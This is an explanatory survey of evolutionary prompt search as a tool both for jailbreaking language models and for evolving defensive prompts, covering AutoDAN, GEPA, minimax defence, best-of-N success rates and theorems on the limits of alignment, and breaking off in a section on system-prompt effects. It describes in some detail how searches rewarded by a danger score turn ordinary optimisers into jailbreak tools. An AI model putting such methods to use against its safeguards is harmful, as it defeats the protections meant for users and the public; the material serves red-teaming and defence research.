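# Evolutionary prompt search for jailbreaking and for alignment

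## What evolutionary prompt search is and what it is used for

Evolutionary prompt search improves a prompt, the text that a language model receives, by trial and selection. A program scores each prompt in a population of candidates, discards the weak ones and makes new candidates by varying the strong ones. Researchers use it to raise scores on ordinary tasks such as sentiment classification and school mathematics. In AI safety, they use it both to find prompts that make a model break its safety rules and to write instructions that help a model follow them.

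Searches for jailbreaks and for defences against them can use much the same algorithm. In *AutoDAN*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) evolved jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. They had a language model rewrite one hand-written jailbreak into a population, and scored each version by how likely it made the target model to begin its answer agreeably. In *Defensive Prompt Patch*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024) evolved a short text that a developer attaches to every user message. They also started with a hand-written prototype and a model's rewrites of it. Their search algorithm, adapted from AutoDAN, likewise changes words within sentences and exchanges whole sentences between candidates. Their main change was to the score, which rises when the model refuses a jailbreak and when it still gives its normal answer to a harmless question.

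### Basic terms

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, and builds an answer one token at a time. A company that builds a product on such a model usually puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before anything the user writes. Safety training happens earlier and changes the model itself. The developer trains the model further on example answers and human ratings so that it learns to decline harmful requests.

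A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to get around that training. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone else, who hides instructions in data that the model reads while it works for the user, such as a web page or an email. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by whose intent the attack works against, which is the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. A defensive prompt is text that a developer adds to the model's input to make it resist either kind of attack.

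Every search ranks its candidates by a number called the fitness. For a mathematics problem, a few lines of code can compare the answer with the right one. Harmfulness can't be checked against a right answer, so researchers often use a judge, which is a second model or a classifier that reads the response and grades it. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), for example, evolves rules that insert punctuation into incoming prompts as a defence, and scores each response from 0 to 10 by how far it fulfilled the harmful request. Papers on attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which the judge (or a simpler test) counts the attack as successful. Papers on defences also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

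How much a searcher can see of the target model limits the choice of method. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- With white-box access, the searcher has the model's weights and internal states and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in any internal number would change the output.
- With black-box access to scores, the searcher can send any input and gets back the probabilities of the possible next tokens.
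- With black-box access to text alone, the searcher sees only the finished answer.

AutoDAN and Defensive Prompt Patch both compute fitness from token probabilities, so they need at least the second level of access. A search that relies on a judge can run at the third level, which is all many commercial services offer.

### The basic loop

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple version of the loop for ordinary tasks. For text classification, it uses a population of $N = 10$ prompts, $T = 10$ rounds, and a development set $D$ of 200 labelled examples.

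1. The search starts from $N$ prompts. Guo and colleagues mixed instructions by people with variations by a language model, to get both good material and variety. The quality of the start matters somewhat. On a five-way sentiment task, a search that began with the ten worst available prompts reached 47.8% accuracy, and one that began with the ten best reached 49.6%.
2. The program scores every prompt $p$ by putting it in front of each example in $D$ and measuring how good the answers are. This takes $N \times |D|$ calls to the target model, here 2,000.
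3. It selects parents. Under the "roulette wheel" rule, prompt $i$ with score $s_i$ becomes a parent with probability $s_i / \sum_j s_j$, so a prompt with twice the score has twice the chance. This step needs no calls.
4. It makes children. Crossover combines parts of two parents, and mutation changes the result. A language model does both here, in response to one instruction, at a cost of one call per child.
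5. It scores the $N$ children on $D$, for another 2,000 calls, puts them together with the $N$ prompts already in the population, and keeps the best $N$ of the $2N$.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 for $T$ rounds and returns the best prompt. Some searches stop earlier, once a candidate is good enough: Liu and colleagues end theirs when the target's response no longer contains a typical refusal phrase.

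Guo and colleagues put the total at $N \times T \times (1 + |D|)$ calls, which comes to 20,100. The formula leaves out another 2,000 calls that score the starting population. Only 100 of all these calls write new prompts, and the rest score them. If a judge model grades each response, the number of scoring calls roughly doubles. This is why papers in this field emphasize the query budget, the number of times a search may call the target model.

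Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the same loop in general form. With $\mathcal{P}_t$ for the population at round $t$ and $F$ for the fitness function, one round is

$$\mathcal{P}_{t+1} = \mathcal{E}\big(\mathcal{P}_t \cup \mathcal{V}(\mathcal{S}(\mathcal{P}_t; F)); F\big),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ selects parents, $\mathcal{V}$ varies them and $\mathcal{E}$ picks the survivors. The purpose of the search enters mainly through $F$. Dong and colleagues accordingly treat attack and defence as two uses of one method.

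Evolutionary search suits text because it needs only a score for each finished candidate, with no gradient. Most optimisation in machine learning follows gradients, which presuppose that the input can change by a tiny amount. Words are discrete, so text can't change that way, and even a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour a lot. Mutation used to limit evolutionary search on text, because older operators change each element of a candidate independently, which usually makes a sentence unreadable. Recent methods use a language model for mutation because it can rewrite a prompt and keep it readable.

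### From EvoPrompt to GEPA

On seven classification tasks with Alpaca-7b, a small open model, EvoPrompt's genetic algorithm raised average accuracy from 71.1% with standard human-written instructions to 76.3%. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), published in the same month, also lets the search improve its own mutations. Each candidate carries a task prompt $P$ and a mutation instruction $M$, and a language model produces the new task prompt from the two: $P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M + P)$. From time to time, the model also rewrites the mutation instruction, using a further instruction $H$: $M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M)$. In each selection tournament, the program draws two candidates, scores them on a random batch of 100 questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Promptbreeder reached 83.9%, against 80.2% for OPRO,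 a rival optimiser. The winning prompt, which few people would have thought to try, was little more than the word "SOLUTION".

Both methods reduce everything that happened in a trial to a single number. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, argued that this wastes most of the information. A failed run leaves behind the model's reasoning, its tool calls, perhaps an error message, and a language model can read all of it. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) therefore works as follows:

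1. It picks a parent prompt from its pool and runs it on a minibatch of three training tasks.
2. A "reflection" model reads the prompt, the full record of each run, the scores and any written feedback, works out what went wrong, and proposes a revised prompt.
3. The revised prompt runs on the same three tasks. If its average score is no better than the parent's, GEPA drops it.
4. If the score has improved, GEPA tests the new prompt on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.
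5. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

The "Pareto" in the name refers to the choice of parent. Suppose that four defensive prompts have these (invented) results:

| Prompt | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 90% |
| C | 75% | 85% |
| D | 86% | 78% |

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates C. Between any two of A, B and D, each is better on one objective and worse on the other, so none of the three is dominated, and together they form the Pareto front. Keeping the whole front lets researchers postpone choosing among them. With a weighted sum, which Xiong and colleagues used for their defensive prompt, the choice depends on the weights. B scores highest with equal weights, and A scores highest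 if refusals count three times as much.

GEPA treats each validation task as a separate objective, so a prompt that is mediocre on average can survive because it solves a task that no other prompt solves. Its selection rule is a little narrower than non-dominance. Only candidates with the top score on at least one task can become parents, and those that lead on more tasks are more likely to be chosen. Under that rule, D, a decent compromise that is best at nothing, would never have offspring. This probably matters less with a hundred or more validation tasks than with two columns. GEPA also has an optional crossover for systems with several prompts, which takes each component's prompt from the line of descent that had improved it. Crossover added about a point to the average gain on GPT-4.1 Mini but reduced it by more than two points on Qwen3 8B.

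GEPA without crossover raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score on six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2, at a total cost of $86. Later tests suggest that gains of this size depend on the task. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GEPA on two recent open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen and from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek. GEPA improved neither model on questions that require combining facts from several documents, and for Qwen the search returned its starting prompt.

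They also work out how far luck can flatter a search. If a program scores $k$ candidates on the same $n$ tasks and keeps the best, the winner will look better than the starting prompt even when no candidate is. The expected illusory gain is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2 \ln k},$$

where $\sigma_\Delta$ is the spread, across tasks, of the score difference between candidate and starting prompt. In one of their runs, with nine candidates and 100 tasks, this came to about 3.8 points. The search had reported a gain of 1.3 points, and on fresh tasks the prompt did slightly worse than the one it replaced. The formula treats candidates as independent, which they aren't, so Giummarra and colleagues offer it only as a rule of thumb. But nothing in it is special to mathematics, and a search that keeps the highest of many harmfulness ratings has the same problem.

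Whether an evolved prompt works on other models is less clear. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts evolved on Qwen3 8B gained 9 points on GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with 12 for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) evolved prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2 with a simplified GEPA, but on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a good hand-written prompt beat the evolved one on both of their benchmarks. But their percentages are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests very small test sets, and the margin on Sonnet was a single problem each time.

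GEPA was built for useful work, but its score can be replaced. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) reports the results of using a score that measures danger.

### How it differs from neighbouring methods

Nasr and colleagues describe gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search and human red-teaming (people trying to break a model by hand) as versions of one cycle of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating. The automated methods differ mostly in what they carry from one round to the next, which in evolutionary search is a population of texts.

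Gradient methods usually keep one string of tokens from step to step and use the model's internals to estimate which substitutions would help. They need white-box access to the target or a substitute model. They can also require many queries. GCG, the best-known gradient attack, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a suffix of only 20 tokens. The result tends to be gibberish, which a filter for improbable text catches easily. Liu and colleagues gave this as their main reason for using a genetic algorithm instead. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

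Reinforcement learning carries over a model's weights from one round to the next. Studies differ in which model they train, so comparisons can mislead. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack trains the model that writes the attacks. When Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, they used GRPO to train the model that performs the task. On Qwen3 8B, GRPO raised the average score over six benchmarks by 3.7 points after 24,000 trial runs per benchmark, while GEPA raised it by 9.6 points with 1,839 to 7,051 runs per benchmark. GRPO did better on one benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems. According to the paper, reinforcement learning often uses hundreds of thousands of runs, so 24,000 is modest, and the comparison favours GEPA most where trials are scarce.

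The method closest to evolutionary prompt search is single-candidate refinement, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on how the last attempt went, without keeping a population. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreaks, classes such methods separately from genetic search for that reason, even where a language model writes the mutations in both. Keeping a population seems to help. Agrawal and colleagues changed only how GEPA, which uses reflective rewriting, chose the parent prompt, and tested the variants on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B. Choosing from the Pareto front gained 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the current best prompt. In the search tree they show for the best-prompt rule, the program found one improvement at the start and then used the rest of its budget on failed attempts to refine it. Keeping a few top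 scorers did not help either, as a version that always worked from the best four prompts gained only 5.1 points.

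## What changes when the goal is reversed

An attacker and a defender can use the same search loop to solve different mathematical problems. The attacker needs one prompt that works against an existing target, while the defender has to choose a defense that will hold up against prompts nobody has written yet.

### The two objectives

Let $a$ be an attack prompt, $d$ a defence such as a system prompt, and $r$ the model's response when it receives both. A judge gives $r$ a harm score $h(r)$ between 0 and 1. Models sample their answers at random, so what matters is the average over responses, $H(a,d) = \mathbb{E}[h(r)]$. The attacker takes the defence as given and solves

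$$\max_a H(a,d).$$

The defender solves

$$\min_d \max_a H(a,d).$$

This is a minimax problem, where the goal is to choose the defence that minimises the damage from the worst attack against it. Dong and colleagues formulate the older version for classifiers, where the attack is a small change to the input, the defence is a choice of model weights, and the model's error takes the place of harm.

Choosing a defence by minimax can give a different answer from choosing by average harm. Suppose that only two attacks exist (the numbers are invented). Defence A allows harm of 0.05 under the first attack and 0.45 under the second, while defence B allows 0.30 under both. A has the lower average, 0.25 against 0.30, so it would score better on a static test that includes each attack once. B is the minimax choice, because an attacker who knows both attacks would use the second one against A and cause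 harm of 0.45.

Most of the practical difficulty comes from the inner maximum, which nobody can compute over all possible prompts. A defensive search instead uses the worst attack it has found, so its estimate can only be too low. An attacker who finds a prompt with $H = 0.8$ has shown that the worst case is at least that bad, provided the judge is right, but a defender who finds nothing above 0.1 may have searched badly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan had 200 tries at each of 40 prompt-injection scenarios in coding. Against Claude Sonnet 5, one version of the attacker succeeded in 0.3% of its attempts. A version that Gray Swan had trained for longer, on more varied attacks, succeeded in 19.5% against the same model in the same scenarios.

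A proper inner search is also expensive. If a defensive search considers 100 candidates and runs a fresh attack search of 20,000 calls against each, it needs two million calls. Co-evolution avoids this by keeping both searches going and letting each use the other's latest results. With $A_t$ for the population of attacks at round $t$ and $D_t$ for the population of defences, Dong and colleagues write

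$$A_{t+1} = U_A(A_t;\, D_t), \qquad D_{t+1} = U_D(D_t;\, A_t),$$

where $U_A$ and $U_D$ each stand for a round of scoring, selection and variation. The attacks get their fitness from the current defences, and the defences get theirs from the current attacks. Nothing in these equations guarantees that the exchange settles down. A defence population that faces only the current attacks can lose its resistance to earlier ones, which is a good reason to keep an archive of old attacks. For systems that carry accepted changes forward, Dong and colleagues add a gate: a proposed update takes effect only if it passes a check, and otherwise the system stays as it was.

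*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) applied the minimax idea to a single defensive suffix. Its algorithm alternates between picking or generating a jailbreak that gets past the current suffix and changing the suffix until the model refuses again. It updates the suffix using gradients, so it isn't evolutionary search, but the alternation is the same.

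### Why a minus sign is not enough

A defensive search needs more than an attack search's fitness function with the sign flipped. Suppose a developer has four candidate system prompts and has measured, for each one, how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones helpfully. Safety is defined as one minus the rate of harmful compliance.

| Prompt | Harmful compliance | Helpfulness | Average of safety and helpfulness |
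|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.760 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.525 |

A search that maximises harm returns prompt 4, and one that minimises harm returns prompt 1. With prompt 1, the model fails to help with 40% of harmless requests. Prompt 2 allows slightly more harm but is far more helpful, and it scores highest when safety and helpfulness count equally. This result isn't very sensitive to the weights. Prompt 1 scores higher than prompt 2 only if safety counts more than six times as much as helpfulness, and prompt 3 does so only if helpfulness counts more than fifteen times as much as safety. Prompt 4 can't score highest under any such weighting, because prompt 3 dominates it.

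A search that only minimises harm drifts towards refusing everything, which is why Defensive Prompt Patch has a two-part score. Attackers sometimes add a second objective too, such as making the prompt read naturally enough to pass a filter. They can drop it when there is no filter, but defenders always need a second objective.

Developers of commercial models face the same trade-off. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company chose a temporarily wider safety margin against cybersecurity jailbreaks while it worked to reduce its classifiers' false alarms. When tested as an agent without Anthropic's extra production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

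### One success against every attempt

The two sides also differ in what counts as winning. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If a defence fails once in a thousand tries ($p = 0.001$), an attacker with 24 tries succeeds about 2.4% of the time, and one with 5,000 tries succeeds about 99.3% of the time. To keep the second attacker below 1%, the defender would need a $p$ of about two in a million, some 500 times lower. An attacker can also spread the tries across targets. As Anthropic points out, the same malicious email can go to a thousand inboxes.

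The formula assumes that attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success. Neither assumption holds very well. The table compares measured rates of prompt injection with those the formula predicts from the average success rate per attempt. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for GPT 5.6 Sol from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and those for Fable 5 from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1.

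| Model | Success per try | Tries | Measured success | Prediction from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5, computer use | 2.5% | 200 | 43% (6 of 14 scenarios) | 99% |

The formula always predicts a worse result for the defender than the actual one, probably because some targets are much harder than others. In the last row, all the successes came from six scenarios, and the 200 tries at each of the other eight all failed.

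Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built this into the formula. They let each harmful request have its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). For large $N$, the average success rate is then roughly

$$1 - C N^{-b},$$

where $b$ and $C$ depend on the shape of the distribution. A small $b$ means that many requests have almost no chance per try, so success climbs slowly. With $b = 0.4$, a value they use in a simulation, and an average success probability of 0.001 as before, 24 tries give 2.3%, nearly the same as the simple formula. But 5,000 tries give only about 65%.

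Using 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. Comparing attacks at a single number of tries can mislead, because their ranking can change with more tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, small random edits to the request succeeded less often than another attack with one try, but more often with fifteen.

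Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the exact shape of the curve. In his model the exponent rises slowly with $N$, so a power law fitted to a few tries would understate the risk at many. With five parameters fitted to up to 100 variations of each request, the model predicted results at 10,000. His tests covered open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and mostly added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outsider can't do to a commercial service.

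Both analyses assume that attempts at a given request are independent draws, so neither describes evolutionary search, where each round's candidates descend from the winners of the previous round. Biroli says his framework leaves out iterative attacks such as AutoDAN. Dependence between attempts could raise or lower the chance of success. A search that learns from its failures improves its chances as it goes, but one whose population has filled with near-copies of a single idea may fail 500 times for the same reason.

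Tests by AI4I (2026) suggest that adaptation can matter much more than the number of tries. Fixed templates, such as encodings and role-play, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. Nearly all confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which a model rewrote the prompt after each refusal. These attacks usually succeeded within one or two rewrites, and further rounds helped little. Extrapolating from a per-try success rate would miss this pattern.

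The same arithmetic applies to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless response in a thousand as harmful, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 5,000 harmless responses is 99.3%. An attacker's best result therefore needs a second check, especially after a long search.

### What only the defender controls

In the minimax formula, $d$ can be anything the defender can change, which includes much more than a prompt. The defender may therefore be better off than the discussion so far suggests.

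Rate limits are the simplest case. In the example with $p = 0.001$, cutting an attacker from 5,000 tries to 24 lowers the chance of a success from 99.3% to 2.4% without changing the model. Repeated attempts also make an attacker easier to notice. Anthropic describes its own tests as deliberately permissive because the attacker optimises directly against the test scenarios and gets many tries, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target system and risks detection with each attempt.

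Filters add separate layers of defense. Anthropic runs probes that inspect incoming data for injected instructions and, in some products, a classifier that blocks dangerous actions in the model's output. If two layers each missed one attack in a hundred and their errors were unrelated, only one in ten thousand would get through both. Real layers miss some of the same attacks, so the gain is smaller. In tests of browser use across 110 environments, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.6% of attempts without these safeguards and in none with them.

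The results were less reassuring against the stronger Gray Swan attacker. Probes reduced its success rate against Claude Opus 5 in coding from 91% of attempts to 18%, but it still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. The probes would therefore have made little difference to an attacker who needs only one success and can make 200 attempts.

A defender who controls the weights can also interfere with the search. *Snare* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a model so that an attacker who optimises a suffix is drawn towards decoys, where the score improves without leading to a real jailbreak, or towards prompts that the defender can trace. The defender accepts that some jailbreaks may succeed and aims to limit the fraction that succeed without leaving a trace. In this setting, the attacker can choose any starting point and update rule and adapt to known defences, so the traps have to work against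 attackers who expect them.

The defender can also retrain the model on successful attacks that come to light, which may stop them from working. The developer can also decide who gets which version. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. This partly avoids the trade-off in the four-prompt example, because one setting no longer has to suit every user.

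Most of these advantages disappear once a developer publishes the weights. An attacker with a private copy can remove the filters and make as many attempts as the hardware allows, and nobody else will see those attempts.

### Whether some prompt always works

If every model has a prompt that elicits any given behaviour, then $\max_a H(a,d)$ is close to 1 for every defence made of text alone, and a defensive prompt can at most make the attack harder to find. Several theorems give some support to this view, but they depend heavily on their assumptions.

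Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model $P$ as a mixture of a badly behaved source of text and a well-behaved one:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before anyone has typed anything, and safety training makes it small. A prompt shifts the weights. Every sentence that $P_-$ would be more likely to write than $P_+$ counts as evidence that the text comes from $P_-$, and the model's continuation changes accordingly. If each such sentence raises the log-odds of the bad source by $\beta$ on average, then $n$ sentences multiply the odds by about $e^{\beta n}$, which eventually overcomes any fixed $\alpha$ above zero. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

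$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences is enough to bring the model's average behaviour within $\epsilon$ of the bad source's level.

The logarithm hurts the defender because making bad behaviour much rarer adds only a few sentences to the prompt an attacker needs. Wolf and colleagues estimated ranges of $\beta$ and $\alpha$ for Llama models, and values at the low end are $\beta = 5$ and $\alpha = e^{-18}$, or about one in 66 million. With these values and $\epsilon = 0.1$, five sentences are enough. Squaring $\alpha$ makes the bad behaviour another 66 million times rarer but raises the requirement only to eight sentences.

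A second theorem shows that if the developer puts a defensive prompt of well-behaved text before the user's message, the attack length that guarantees success grows in proportion to the length of that prompt. With the values Wolf and colleagues measured for one behaviour, ten sentences of defensive prompt would require up to about 20 more sentences from the attacker. Sampling $n$ answers and showing the user only the best one adds only $\log n / \beta$ sentences, or 1.4 for a thousand answers at $\beta = 5$. Conversation helps the defender more, because the model's refusals become part of the text and count as evidence for $P_+$.

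It is unclear how much of this applies to real systems. Treating the model as a mixture is a weak assumption, since any distribution can be split in two. The stronger assumptions are that the bad source stays bad whatever the prompt, and that the two sources remain distinguishable however long the text gets. Training also teaches a chat model to treat the user's words differently from its own, so hostile sentences from a user may not be evidence about how the model will answer. The theorem also covers only a frozen model with no filters around it.

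Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the two sources from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for $P_-$. About three sentences of the copy's text were enough to make the original model behave badly too, and a standard aligning prompt delayed this by roughly one sentence. This fits the theory quite well. But the behaviours tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are very different from dangerous technical help, and a model that adopts a bad character doesn't necessarily give correct instructions. They also found that $\beta$ was about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the one without safety training. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

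Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, reach a similar-sounding conclusion without a mixture. They prove that transformers of the common design are almost always surjective, meaning that every possible output can be produced by some input, however the model was trained. But the inputs in the proof are sequences of arbitrary vectors, while a user can send only text, which corresponds to a limited set of vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab note that the theorem therefore does not directly cover attacks by prompt. Even when a suitable input exists, finding it may not be feasible. An attacker who aims at one exact output must also know that output already, which is a serious limit for someone seeking a secret recipe but not for someone trying to control a drone's flight path. An attacker can get around this limit by forcing only an agreeable opening and letting the model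 supply the rest, as AutoDAN tries to do.

In a July 2026 post, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader objected that the paper behind the first claim was about jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection seems fair, because the theorems above concern models that read everything as one stream. Schneier's second claim has better support. On the benchmark he cites, attackers broke Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor.

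Existence proofs leave open how hard the search is. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, address this by writing the attack in the form that developers use for safety training:

$$\max_\rho\; \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\rho}\left[R_{\text{unsafe}}(q)\right] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_0).$$

Here $\rho$ is a model that writes suffixes $q$ for a harmful request, $R_{\text{unsafe}}$ rewards suffixes that make the target comply, and the KL term penalises $\rho$ for straying from an ordinary language model $\rho_0$, which keeps the suffixes readable. Their method, LIAR, doesn't train $\rho$ at all. It draws $N$ suffixes from $\rho_0$ and keeps the best. They bound the gap between this and an optimal attacker $\rho^*$ by

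$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho_0)}{N-1},$$

which shrinks to zero as $N$ grows.

The bound can't apply to success rates in general. Suppose only one suffix works and $\rho_0$ produces it once in a billion samples. The KL term is then about 20.7, so the bound gives 0.02 for $N = 1{,}001$. Yet a thousand samples would almost certainly miss the suffix. Beetham and colleagues warn that their guarantees hold under certain theoretical conditions and may not carry over to real systems.

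LIAR used the small model GPT-2 to write suffixes, with 100 tries for each of 104 harmful requests. It succeeded on 96% of the requests against Llama 3.3 70B and 37% against GPT-4.1. An answer counted as a success if its first few words passed a keyword test, so some of these answers may have been harmless. The theorem has the same form for both targets, so the difference between them had to be measured.

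## Tests that turn an ordinary prompt optimiser towards harm

Taking an optimiser built for useful work and changing only its metric is the most direct test of whether attack and defence can use the same tool. Several such tests use DSPy, an open-source framework in which a developer builds a program out of language-model calls and supplies a metric, and an optimiser improves the prompts. Haize Labs, a red-teaming company, published an early example in August 2024. Its program attacked Vicuna, an open model, by passing each harmful request through five layers of model calls. MIPRO, one of DSPy's optimisers, tuned the prompts, guided by a judge. Haize Labs reported an attack success rate of 10% for the raw requests, 26% for the untuned program and 44% after tuning, so optimisation accounted for about half of the improvement.

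Anyone can download these optimisers. GEPA's public code page lists more than 50 production uses at companies including Shopify, Databricks and Dropbox. Some attack tools are now openly based on them. *REPRO* (2026), for example, keeps the population, Pareto selection and reflective rewriting of modern prompt optimisers but replaces the helpfulness metric.

### Rewarding danger

In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, which appeared at a student research workshop in March 2026, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues tried this on newer models. They searched for the system prompt $s$ that maximises

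$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[J(x, M(s,x))\right],$$

where $x$ is a harmful question, $M(s,x)$ is the target model's answer and $J$ is a danger score from 0 to 1. GPT-5.1 acted as the judge. Under its instructions, a clear refusal scores 0, practically useful help with something harmful scores above 0.6, and detailed instructions score above 0.9. The 150 questions came in equal parts from two public benchmarks, HarmfulQA and JailbreakBench.

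They ran three DSPy optimisers, of which only GEPA is strictly evolutionary. MIPROv2 uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of which combinations of instructions and examples are likely to score well. SIMBA works through small batches of questions and adds rules or examples drawn from the model's better and worse attempts. The table gives the mean danger scores.

| Target model | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | SIMBA |
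|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.090 | 0.477 | 0.746 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.469 | 0.581 | 0.623 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.046 | 0.236 | 0.103 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.734 | 0.704 | 0.774 |

GEPA alone raised the score by 0.39 for Qwen, 0.25 for Llama, 0.19 for Claude and 0.09 for Gemini. All twelve scores went up, but luck in selection may explain part of each increase because Shamsi and colleagues describe no separate set of test questions. Giummarra and colleagues' rule of thumb puts the illusory gain at roughly 0.05 if a search picks the best of ten prompts on 150 questions and the score differences have a spread of 0.3 (the ten and the 0.3 are guesses). Luck could therefore explain MIPROv2's gains of about 0.06 on Claude and Gemini, but it can't explain Qwen's rise from 0.09 to 0.79.

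Before any optimisation, Gemini scored higher than Llama did after any of the three searches. The starting prompt already told the model always to answer, which probably raised Gemini's score and means the baseline doesn't describe Gemini with a normal system prompt. Even so, the paper's statement that the proprietary models had stronger baseline safety holds for Claude but not for Gemini.

The text also ranks the optimisers SIMBA, GEPA, MIPROv2 for all models, but in the table MIPROv2 beat GEPA on Llama and, by a wide margin, on Qwen. The ranking wouldn't mean much in any case, because GEPA ran on a lighter preset budget than MIPROv2 and each search used a single random seed. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, repeat each attack several times against a randomly seeded target and score it by its average success. This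 accounts for noise in the target's answers, but a researcher comparing optimisers would also have to repeat the whole search.

A bigger worry is that the judge's score was also the objective. An optimiser will find whatever raises that score, including the judge's mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case in which a judge's score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the optimiser had discovered certain keywords, with no matching gain in quality. Shamsi and colleagues used a judge, GPT-5.1, from a different model family than any target. They also checked 25 randomly chosen answers by hand and thought the judge had scored them all sensibly. Even with no errors in 25, the true error rate could be as high as 11% (at 95% confidence), and errors may be more common among answers that an optimiser has pushed towards high scores. Still, Shamsi and colleagues' examples show plain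 refusals turning into concrete help, so the larger increases are unlikely to be mostly judge error.

Businesses that buy access through an API can usually edit the system prompt, as can anyone who runs an open-weight model, but ordinary users of a chat product can't. The results therefore describe what a malicious or careless developer could do, and apply only loosely to someone typing into a chat window.

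It also isn't clear what kind of change the optimised prompts produced. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) borrows signal detection theory to separate two things: how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, and how readily it refuses in general. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, $F$ the share of harmless ones that it refuses, and $z$ the function that converts a share into the corresponding point on a normal curve. The standard measures are

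$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big).$$

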